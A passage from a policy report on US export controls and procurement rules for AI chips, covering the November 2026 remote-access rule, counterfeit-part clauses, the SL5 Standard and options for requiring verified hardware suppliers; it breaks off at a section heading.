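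It is far cheaper for a developer to ask about a server's history before buying it than to discover later that smugglers supplied it. Because the prohibition covers "use", if the developer learns this six months after installation, running, storing or selling the server becomes a risk from that day. It would need permission from BIS to do any of these, and the usual licence exceptions would not help. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

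### The May 2025 guidance

On 13 May 2025 BIS published its guidance on diversion, which lists eleven red flags for sellers of AI chips and seven checks to make on new customers. Several of the red flags concern the customer's identity, such as an office address that belongs to a law firm or a shipping company, or a refusal to say where the parent company is based. Another is a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the machines. US officials later said Nvidia should have noticed this last red flag about OBON.

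One recommended check is whether the customer was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began. Hao Global, the shell company in Operation Gatekeeper, would have passed because it was an older company, though dormant. But it had received no advanced chips before that date, which would have triggered one red flag on the list, and its vacant office should have triggered another.

The red flag for new chip customers is so broad that most AI companies founded since 2022 would trigger it. The seller can still go ahead with the sale, but has to find a satisfactory explanation first and should keep the evidence. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) advises keeping records for at least five years.

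BIS also recommends a signed end-user certificate, a written statement from the data center that it can run the servers, and a visit by the seller or an independent auditor. It suggests extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Ten megawatts can power about 8,000 H100s, assuming each eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts. These steps are optional, but a seller who skips them will find it harder to deny knowing about a violation later.

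In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS warns that anyone who uses Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, risks breaching GP10. BIS reasons that such chips are probably designed with US software or made with equipment derived from US technology. If so, the designer would have needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. BIS considers it highly probable that at least one of these licences was missing.

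The warning applies worldwide. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concludes that the warning effectively requires a licence for any use of these chips. A buyer is supposed to confirm with the supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the designs and the delivery of the chips. The only stated exception is for someone who obtains a chip solely to analyse what it can do.

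Both documents still appear to be in force. BIS has not publicly withdrawn either, and law firms' summaries of the November 2026 rule do not list them among the provisions it removed. The Ascend warning also still has its legal basis. It depends on General Prohibition 10 and on a rule extending US jurisdiction to foreign-made chips, which BIS kept in November, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

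### The AI Diffusion Rule and the confusion after it

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and put controls on the weights of some AI models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations.

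Exporters then had to guess which parts still applied. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, added to the confusion on 12 May 2026 by finding that the announcement was a "rule" that could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026) expected little practical effect, since the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

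On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified that sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to a restricted company anywhere in the world, and that the May 2025 announcement had not changed this. The requirement therefore already covered sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Lawyers quoted in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) saw this as more a clarification than a new restriction.

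Under the same guidance, data centers that might have received chips without a valid licence did not have to stop using them "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). Mondaq adds that this applied to bona fide operators who were otherwise following the EAR, so it would not have protected smugglers.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

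None of this clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else owned. BIS addressed that with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50), which the Federal Register published on 19 November 2026. The rule took effect the same day and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could still amend it.

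The central provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to about 750 H100 chips.

If a data center company in Japan orders 200 H100 servers, the server maker first has to find out who the data center's customers are, and knowing where they are based is not enough. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects the seller to obtain and keep records of the data center's checks on its customers, including whether owners from restricted countries directly or indirectly control any of those customers.

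Lawyers disagree about what follows if the data center refuses to answer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) read the rule as presuming that the seller knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review and A&O Shearman describe the refusal as a red flag that the seller must resolve. On either reading the seller should not ship without an answer, but the presumption would make it much easier to prove a case against a seller who did.

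If the answers are satisfactory and the server maker ships without a licence, it must tell the Japanese company that changing the servers to a restricted use later will require BIS's permission, and that the company must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

A year later, the data center rents 100 of the servers, with 800 chips, to a Chinese-owned company. The servers haven't moved, but BIS counts the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the data center itself now needs a licence. It would need one even if it had bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original export.

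The data center can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, which are networked to share work as if they were one. It also can't avoid the limit by using a middleman. According to the rule's preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a restricted company or supplies models to one.

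BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Data centers that serve only "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or content for users, need no licence if the supplier files a report with BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or software, so it would not cover language models.

#### Existing operators

Data centers that already supplied "significant" computing power to restricted companies before the rule was published have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". Applying by the deadline does not appear to be enough, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists what happens to operators who apply but get no decision in time as an open question. The rule does not define "significant", though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to assume that it includes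 anything above 12 million TPP.

#### Five more countries

A separate provision, in section 742.6, requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries where such shipments now need a licence. The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

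Goods already in transit on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. The rule also leaves factories fewer ways to accept work from chip designers that BIS has not approved.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

BIS introduced TPP in its 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths. The formula is:

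TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. Chip makers usually count both operations in their advertised speeds, so TPP is usually the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS uses the speed for ordinary ("dense") calculations and ignores the higher figures that makers quote for data with many zeros.

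The H100 in its SXM form performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

At 8 bits it is twice as fast, 1,979 trillion, and the result is the same. Dividing the limit by this figure gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore rent at most 757 H100s to restricted companies without exceeding the limit. TechCrunch rounded this to 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The maximum is also 757 for the H200, which has more memory but the same processing speed. The table adds the newer B200, using the server prices and power draws assumed earlier for OBON.

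| | H100 or H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Chips needed to exceed the limit | 758 | 334 |
| Eight-chip servers | 95 | 42 |
| Approximate cost | $25 million | $17 million |
| Power, without cooling | 0.95 MW | 0.6 MW |

This is a small installation. A training run on the scale that UnemploymentLabs estimated for DeepSeek and Moonshot, say 3,000 B200s for ten weeks, would take about 90 weeks on 333 B200s, even with no loss of efficiency. The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive each year without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives that allowance as 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s.

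The rule counts computing power by data center or linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently avoid it by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. That would be awkward for training, because the chips exchange data constantly and connecting the sites might make them "linked". It would work better for running finished models, because each site can answer users' requests on its own.

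### What the rule means for three buyers

#### A US-headquartered developer building in Malaysia

The developer can import its chips without the new Malaysian licence. Its supplier has to report each month's shipments to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product and its classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The developer has to provide much of this information and could lose the exemption if the supplier misses a report.

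The exemption covers only the country licence. WilmerHale points out that section 744.24 has no exception for data centers run by US companies. If the developer later rents spare capacity to Chinese companies and goes over the limit, it needs a licence.

If a Malaysian neocloud buys the chips and rents them to the US developer, it is less clear whether the developer counts as the "end user", because the neocloud receives the hardware and the developer only uses it remotely. This is a question to settle with BIS or a lawyer before signing.

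#### A non-US developer renting from a neocloud

A French developer that rents chips in Germany exports nothing, and the licence duties fall on the neocloud and its suppliers. The developer will still have to answer questions about its ownership, including any Chinese investors with a degree of control. The neocloud will also want to know who uses the developer's models. If the developer supplies a model to a Chinese company, the capacity it rents may count towards the neocloud's 12 million TPP.

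The developer has reason to ask the neocloud questions in return. If the neocloud has large Chinese tenants and no licence by 17 February, it could lose access to new chips halfway through the developer's contract. A neocloud in Singapore or Malaysia also needs a licence for every new shipment. Neoclouds usually can't name other tenants because of confidentiality, but they can say whether they have applied for a licence and how close they are to the limit.

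#### A Chinese-headquartered developer renting abroad

The change affects this developer most, because renting in Southeast Asia had been legal, as The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* notes. The developer can still rent small amounts, but a provider that goes over the limit needs a licence. BIS has not said what it will consider when deciding whether to grant one.

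The developer's rental may require a licence even below 12 million TPP. BIS says an older provision, section 744.23, already requires a licence to supply chips on behalf of a restricted company, including one that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. On this reading, renting 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data center could require a licence, although 300 chips are well under the new limit.

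Developers in China have limited alternatives at home. BIS reviews applications to ship certain less powerful chips to China case by case, and presumes that it will refuse applications for other chips. Conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 limit shipments of each approved product to half the volume sold for use in the United States and require the Chinese buyer to screen its own remote users. Huawei's chips are available, but BIS considers using them a breach of General Prohibition 10. It has little means of enforcing that inside China.

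### Objections to the rule

Lawyers have objected most strongly to BIS's claim that section 744.23 has always covered chips supplied for a Chinese company's remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "significant but contestable". BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

BIS relies on the wording of the older provision, which restricts exports "for an entity" with a restricted headquarters. An export can be for someone who never takes delivery, so the provision can be read this way. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. That advice concerned the rental service, while the current position concerns the shipment of the chips, so the two are consistent, though only narrowly.

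BIS's May 2025 guidance is hard to reconcile with the claim that most remote use by Chinese companies already needed a licence. The guidance warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies might require a licence, but only if the supplier knew that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It did not mention a broader requirement, which is odd if one already existed. Operators who relied on the guidance can reasonably argue that they acted in good faith, but they must now decide whether to report a possible violation.

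It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access at all. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill that would have given it this power, the Remote Access Security Act, and that Congress has not passed it. The rule addresses this by regulating hardware and treating a change of use as a transfer. BIS already defined transfers this way in May 2025, but applying the definition to servers that stay in the same rack with the same owner stretches it considerably. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

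Businesses in the region are more worried about cost and delay. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* describes shipments stalling while suppliers work out what information they need, which buyers may not have. Nvidia and others have reportedly paused or reduced deliveries to Singapore, though Singapore's government says the reports are unconfirmed. The burden is also uneven. The economist Ramkishen Rajan told The Business Times, in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, that "two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules".

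Early evidence on the compliance burden is mixed. The Singaporean telecom company Singtel expects minimal impact on its 6-megawatt AI service, which has mostly public sector and research customers and has already installed 4 megawatts. Such an operator can easily describe its customers, but a neocloud with hundreds of tenants, some owned through several layers of holding companies, will find this much harder. Because the limit is low, even fairly small operators have to try to describe theirs. BIS could reduce the burden by raising the limit or publishing a standard form for the ownership checks. Some burden is unavoidable, though, because the rule is meant to find the customers who are hardest to identify.

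Finally, the United States depends on other governments to make the rule work. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, as The Straits Times reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore's customs officers will therefore not check whether shipments meet US licence requirements.

Wong also offered to facilitate US inspections and promised firm action against companies that use Singapore to evade the controls. Singapore can prosecute dishonest buyers under its own law, as in its 2025 fraud case. Its home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Investigators could then compare those figures with suppliers'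 records.

The United States can also apply pressure without going through a foreign court. It can stop a data center from buying more chips, and under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and sanctions on their companies. These threats are serious for a neocloud that wants to grow, but matter much less to a shell company that plans to make one large purchase and disappear.

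### How far the sourcing duty goes

The EAR does not require developers to buy from verified suppliers. Export law mainly concerns where hardware is going, so it makes sellers investigate their customers, whereas a developer choosing a supplier wants to know where the hardware has been. General Prohibition 10 is the main rule that covers the hardware's past. It gives buyers good reason to ask about previous owners, follow up suspicious answers and keep a record, but it does not specify how much inquiry is enough.

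Even this duty would rarely apply to a US developer buying for a domestic data center, because General Prohibition 10 covers items "exported or to be exported" and most such servers have never left the country and are not about to. The customer checks in section 744.24 concern foreign data centers. The Chip Security Act, one of the further measures Congress is considering, also addresses where chips go, by requiring location checks on exported chips.

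Export law also doesn't regulate chip quality. A distributor with every necessary licence could deliver used GPUs as new, or a server with altered firmware, without breaking any of the rules described here.

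## What procurement law and security standards require of AI developers

Rules about where hardware has been come mainly from government purchasing. A contract to sell to the US government can specify which suppliers a company may use, what records it must keep and what it must certify. An AI developer without government customers has none of these duties, one that sells the government access to a model has some, and one that delivers servers has the most.

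Security standards cover more of the buying process, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### Defense rules on counterfeit parts

The oldest of these duties comes from section 818 of the fiscal year 2012 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. Two clauses in defense contracts, each with its own final rule, put it into effect. The first requires contractors to run a system for detecting counterfeits (Department of Defense, 2014), and the second controls where they buy electronic parts (Department of Defense, 2016).

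The second clause, *252.246-7008 Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), sets an order of preference:

1. If a part is still in production or in stock, the contractor buys it from the original manufacturer, an authorised supplier, or a supplier that gets such parts only from those two.
2. If the part is out of production and none of those sources has it in stock, the contractor may use another supplier that it has vetted under industry standards for preventing counterfeits. The contractor takes responsibility for the part's authenticity, and the government can review the choice of supplier.
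3. If the contractor buys from anyone else, or can't confirm that the part is new, it must promptly tell the government's contracting officer. It must also inspect, test and authenticate the part and keep the results.

A contractor that is neither the original manufacturer of a part nor an authorised supplier must also be able to trace the part from the manufacturer to the government. If it can't, it must test the part.

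Suppose a contractor is building GPU servers for a military base. The GPU is a current model, but every authorised seller has a six-month waiting list, and an independent broker has 200 in stock. On a literal reading, the contractor can't use the second step because the GPU is still in production. The 2016 rule changed "or" to "and" in that step, so a part must be both out of production and out of stock to qualify. The contractor can still buy from the broker, but only if it notifies the government and tests the GPUs. The strictest treatment makes sense here because buyers are most tempted to use brokers during a shortage.

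The clause gives less protection against counterfeit components inside a server. Contractors must pass it on to their subcontractors, except original manufacturers, a term that includes companies that build their own branded products from bought components. A server maker could therefore be exempt, even though a relabelled voltage regulator is more likely than a fake GPU to enter a server at the factory.

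The detection clause, *252.246-7007 Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), closes some of this gap because it has no such exception. However, it applies to a main contractor only if the contractor is subject to the Cost Accounting Standards, which are government accounting rules for certain federal contractors. The version for subcontractors leaves out this limit, so a small supplier to a large defense company can have a duty that it would not have as a main contractor.

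The detection system has to cover twelve areas, including staff training, testing, tracing, and reports of suspected counterfeits to a shared government and industry database. If the system is inadequate, the government can withhold payments, and the contractor may have to pay to replace the counterfeits.

The clause counts used parts sold as new and parts with false serial numbers as counterfeit if someone knowingly misrepresented them. It also counts unauthorised alterations passed off as original, which would cover some tampered hardware. Diverted hardware is outside the definition because it is genuine, though the order of preference would steer a contractor away from many of the brokers who sell it.

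Neither clause applies to a developer that sells only access to its models. *246.870-3 Contract clauses* requires them in a contract for services only if the contractor will supply electronic parts as part of the service. When the Department of Defense proposed the sourcing clause, it described the duty as covering parts that contractors provide to the department. A developer could train a model on counterfeit GPUs in its own data center and sell the military access to the model without breaching either clause. If it installed the same GPUs on a military base, both the order of preference and the tracing duty would apply.

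### The ban on certain Chinese chips

Section 5949 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023 will affect more of the hardware in the developer's own data center. From 23 December 2027, it will bar federal agencies from buying electronic products and services that include chips from the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Secretaries of Commerce and Defense can add other companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

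The rule that will put the ban into contracts has been proposed but does not appear to be final yet. The FAR Council, which writes purchasing rules for all federal agencies, accepted comments on *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) until April 2026. The rule would apply to purchases of any size. It would exempt most commercial services, but not information technology services.

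The proposal defines an electronic service as any service that uses electronic products, so selling an agency access to a model would almost certainly count, and the developer would have to consider the servers that process the agency's requests. It is less clear how the rule would treat a separate cluster used only for training, since the agency receives no service from it. National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* describes early doubts about whether the ban would extend to equipment that contractors use in their own business. The proposed text prohibits only what a contractor provides to the government, which suggests that it would not cover a cluster with no connection to federal work.

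Before bidding, the developer would make a "reasonable inquiry" and certify the result. If it didn't know who made the chips in its servers, it would have to get its server maker to inquire and certify, and the server maker would do the same with its suppliers. Nvidia's GPUs are unlikely to be a problem, because none of the foundries and memory suppliers that Nvidia names in its annual report is on the list. The risk is greater in the storage drives, ordinary memory and small support chips, which come from many more companies.

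Each company in this chain may rely in good faith on the certificate from the one below, and none has to commission an independent audit. This keeps costs down, but a relabelled chip would pass through with the wrong maker's name on every certificate. The inquiry is useful for identifying honest suppliers that use the banned companies' chips, but it was not designed to catch dishonest suppliers.

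A contractor that later suspects a banned chip got past its checks has 72 hours to report it. The law allows up to 60 days, but the FAR Council chose a deadline close to those for cyber incidents. A contractor that reports in time faces no civil liability on the basis of its report if another company made the product. If the contractor made the product itself, it also has to show that it made a thorough effort to find and remove the chips.

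The exceptions are generous to developers with large existing fleets. A contractor would not have to replace chips in equipment it acquired before the ban starts, and could keep using banned parts to repair it. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year. Agencies can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time. A developer that fills its data centers in 2027 could therefore run federal work on those machines for years without removing any banned chips.

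The government expects the rule to cost $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. Companies would bear about $1.8 billion of the total. Several companies that commented on an earlier notice warned that the electronics supply chain is complex and that a banned part can enter at almost any stage.

One provision would help developers with no government business. Chip designers that are federal contractors or subcontractors, and that buy from SMIC or from companies the two secretaries add to the list, would have to tell their private customers which products contain the banned chips. The rule doesn't say how, so the notice could be a line on a website that a developer would have to look for.

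### The 2026 law on AI security

Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 is the only one of the three laws written for AI. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. The section, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department. That includes developers that sell only models and cloud providers that host them.

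The law requires the framework to address supply chain risks and gives counterfeit parts as an example. It is less certain how much this will affect GPUs. The law defines the technology it protects as an AI system and "all associated components", but the components it lists are code, weights, training methods, data and testing software. The department could read the reference to counterfeit parts as a reason to include hardware, or write a framework mostly about software.

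Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. A developer could use this to argue against X-raying every batch of accelerators, for example, though it would be harder to argue against keeping purchase records.

The law has been in force since December 2025, but contractors have no specific obligations under it until the department writes the requirements. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update by 16 June 2026. The closest precedent is CMMC, the department's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, which began with a provision in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020 and was finalised in autumn 2025. At a similar pace, binding AI requirements would arrive in the early 2030s.

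The table compares the three laws.

| | Section 818 | Section 5949 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | Defense contractors that supply electronic parts or products containing them | Companies selling products or IT services to any federal agency | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Defense Department |
| What they must show | Approved sources, and tracing records or test results | A certificate, after reasonable inquiry, that banned chips are absent | Whatever the department's framework requires |
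| Developer selling only model access | Not covered | Probably covered, for the servers providing the service | Covered |
| Developer supplying servers | Covered | Covered | Covered if the servers are part of an AI system for the department |
| Status | Final rules issued in 2014 and 2016 | Rule proposed in February 2026, ban due in December 2027 | Enacted in December 2025 with no deadline for the framework |

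Section 836 of the 2026 act, a related provision, could help private buyers sooner. It requires the Defense Department to set up a public register by 1 January 2027, according to King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA Domestic Sourcing, Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Acquisition Reforms*. Companies can use the register to attest that their products meet certain sourcing requirements. Registration is voluntary and companies write their own statements, so an entry would only be a starting point for questions to a supplier.

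### The SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written outside government, is the most detailed attempt to set out what a frontier developer should do. It is named after Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined for the research institute RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A developer at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues picture an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

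The standard was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project. Its participants include AI companies, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The standard's acknowledgements name security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the document says this doesn't imply that they endorse it. Involving companies that would have to follow the standard makes it more likely to be practical, but also gives them a chance to weaken it.

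Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft that no developer has to follow. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they decide to. The draft adapts NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and adds guidance for AI. The table lists the controls that most affect hardware buyers.

| Control | What the draft asks for | What it leaves open |
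|---|---|---|
| Supplier diversity, SR-3(1) | Several sources for critical components where feasible, and other safeguards where not | Which safeguards make up for having one supplier |
| Flow-down, SR-3(3) | Security terms in subcontracts, and checks on suppliers' own suppliers and the companies that supply them | The terms themselves |
| Assessment before acceptance, SR-5(2) | Tests of security features on a sample of accelerators | Sample size, and what to do if one fails |
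| Supplier review, SR-6 | Continuous assessment of all suppliers against the same criteria | The score a supplier needs |
| Inspection, SR-10 | Physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards | How many units, and how often |
| Component authenticity, SR-11 | Lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers | How a supplier qualifies, and where to report counterfeits |
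| Supplier inventory, SR-13 | A record of every supplier, its products and its risk level | How often to update it |

For every row except the assessment before acceptance, the draft's guidance begins with an instruction to apply NIST SP 800-161, a general guide to managing cybersecurity risks in supply chains. So does the guidance for four of the five controls on acquiring systems, including the one on testing for counterfeits. This avoids rewriting an established guide, but SP 800-161 is for organisations of all kinds, so two developers could both claim to follow the draft while one inspects every server and the other inspects five a year.

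In the assessment before acceptance, the developer has to confirm that an accelerator can keep the host computer out of its memory, rejects unsigned firmware, and produces valid attestations, which are signed statements about its identity and firmware. These tests could reveal a batch that lacks the features the developer paid for, but they are much less likely to detect tampering with only a few chips. If ten accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 have been altered and the developer tests a random 100, there is about a 10% chance that the sample includes any of the ten.

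Several controls require more bargaining power than most buyers have. Under SA-4, for example, purchase contracts should specify the accelerator's security features, and the developer should discuss them with the chip maker before the design is final. The largest customers may be able to do this, but a company renting 500 GPUs from a neocloud can't. Using several suppliers is also difficult, because moving part of a training run from Nvidia's chips to AMD's would mean rewriting and retesting software. Many developers would therefore have to rely on other, unspecified safeguards.

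Money would not solve all of these problems. Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial accelerators fall short of the standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and vendors' security claims exclude physical attacks. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time. It also suggests the US government's Trusted Foundry program as a source for some components, but private companies can use the program only for government work.

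The draft covers the accelerator's own security in much more detail, while the defense clauses are clearer about which seller to try first and what to do when that seller has no stock. None of the draft's nine supply chain controls deals with diverted hardware, so a developer could meet all of them with smuggled GPUs that were genuine and well tested.

### NIST's draft and RAND's level 3

NIST's own draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, covers sourcing in far less detail. Guo and Tomlinson describe the hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, and blame intense demand for AI equipment. But they put supply chain controls outside the document's scope and leave them to a related initiative. Their proposed solutions include a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks software before it runs. This can catch altered firmware on a server after it arrives, but it doesn't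 help a buyer choose a supplier. The draft has no requirement on any of the seven points in the table.

SP 800-239, whose comment period closed in September 2026, is also voluntary, but contracts could make it binding. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that federal contractors already have to implement SP 800-53 and that some government purchases require SP 800-161. If the related initiative produces supply chain guidance, a similar contract term could make that guidance compulsory for developers with federal customers.

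RAND's level 3 is the middle benchmark in Nevo and colleagues' report, though it is sometimes treated as a standard of its own. There appears to be no separate document against which an auditor could certify a developer. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses a parallel scale for protecting the research ideas behind AI models. Supply chain assurance starts at level 3 of that scale, alongside measures such as insider-risk controls, and the top two levels might require separate, compartmentalised supply chains. On this scale, some checking of suppliers is appropriate well before a developer tries to withstand the most capable states.

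The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training sites. It recommends starting from SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and adding AI-specific requirements. The SL5 draft takes a similar approach. The added requirements would be useful to a buyer only if they included the numbers that the draft leaves out.

### Frontier AI laws

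Laws aimed at frontier developers focus on dangerous model behavior and model theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and alteration, but it doesn't have to cover where the hardware came from. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treat security mainly as protecting the model. Neither has anything like the order of preference for suppliers in the defense clauses.

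SB 53 could still have an indirect effect. The framework a developer publishes has to describe how it incorporates national standards and industry best practice, and the state can seek a civil penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. A developer that wrote SP 800-161 or the SL5 Standard into its framework would therefore make a voluntary standard legally binding on itself. It would have little reason to do this unless its customers or competitors pushed it to.

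### Ways to impose a general duty

A frontier developer with no federal customers can currently buy accelerators from almost anyone, as long as it doesn't knowingly deal in smuggled goods. Lawmakers, regulators or financiers could change this.

#### A statute

Congress could require every developer above a certain size to use verified suppliers. It could copy the order of preference from the defense clause, which contractors have worked with since 2016. A statute would treat competitors equally and cover developers that avoid government work.

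A statute on chip sourcing would also have to cover cloud providers, because developers that rent chips have no purchase records to show. A strict version would give chip makers more power, since they decide which suppliers are authorised and could shut out independent resellers. Thin evidence of harm also weakens the case for a statute. No counterfeit data center GPU has been publicly confirmed, so legislators would be imposing costs on the whole industry to prevent something that may be rare. A duty to keep purchase and serial number records would be easier to justify than compulsory testing, because the records would also help against diversion, which is well documented.

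#### A licence condition

BIS could add sourcing terms to the export licenses it grants to suppliers of foreign data centers. An operator might have to keep a record of each accelerator's previous owners, for example, and show it on request. BIS could enforce this by refusing to license further chip exports to operators that broke the terms.

This would miss most of the largest US training sites, because domestic purchases don't need an export licence. It would also make BIS, whose expertise is in where goods are going, responsible for judging whether they are genuine.

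#### Government contracts

Contracts are probably the quickest way to apply sourcing rules to AI developers. The Defense Department could use section 1513 to extend its existing sourcing and tracing rules to the data centers that host its AI systems. The government has also enforced security terms in the past. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady series of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity requirements but not done the work to meet them. Crowell & Moring expects the Defense Department's AI requirements to influence the wider market because the department buys so much.

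But a developer could meet the terms in one small cluster for government customers and change nothing elsewhere. If the contract covered only the servers that run the finished model, the terms would not apply to the much larger cluster that trained it. A developer that earns most of its money from private customers could also realistically decline the work.

#### An audit standard

An industry body could turn the SL5 draft into a standard with sample sizes, deadlines and pass marks, and independent auditors could then check developers against it. The body could update the standard much faster than Congress could amend a law, and developers outside the United States could adopt it. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors of AI companies, who could check purchasing records if the companies or the government asked them to.

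The quality of an audit would depend on who chooses the auditor. In the Supermicro case, a manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" one. The SL5 draft similarly questions whether a company's certification of its own secure building gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A hardware audit would be more convincing if the auditor picked the servers to examine and got the serial numbers directly from the manufacturer.

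#### Insurance and lending terms

Lenders have a commercial reason to care where GPUs come from. Young cloud companies, known as neoclouds, borrow against their GPUs, and a lender could lose its collateral if the machines turned out to be counterfeit, missing or liable to seizure. The lender could ask for purchase records before releasing the money and count the machines every few months afterwards. These loan terms would cover neoclouds that are often not subject to government purchasing rules, and they would not require new legislation.

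An insurer would find the risk harder to price because it would have few known losses on which to base a premium. Insurers and lenders would also care about some faults more than others. A lender might never look for a hidden backdoor, for example, because a server with one can have the same resale value as a clean server. The richest developers, whose models are the most attractive targets, can also buy much of their hardware without borrowing against it.

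## Choosing suppliers with approved-vendor lists

AI developers can limit which suppliers they buy from even when no law requires it, usually by keeping an approved-vendor list of suppliers that have passed a qualification test. Purchasing staff can order freely from these suppliers but need special approval to buy from anyone else.

The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies about 90% of the military's repair parts, has kept approved-vendor lists for electronic parts since 2009. Its rules are public, and a private company could copy most of them.

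### Building and running a list

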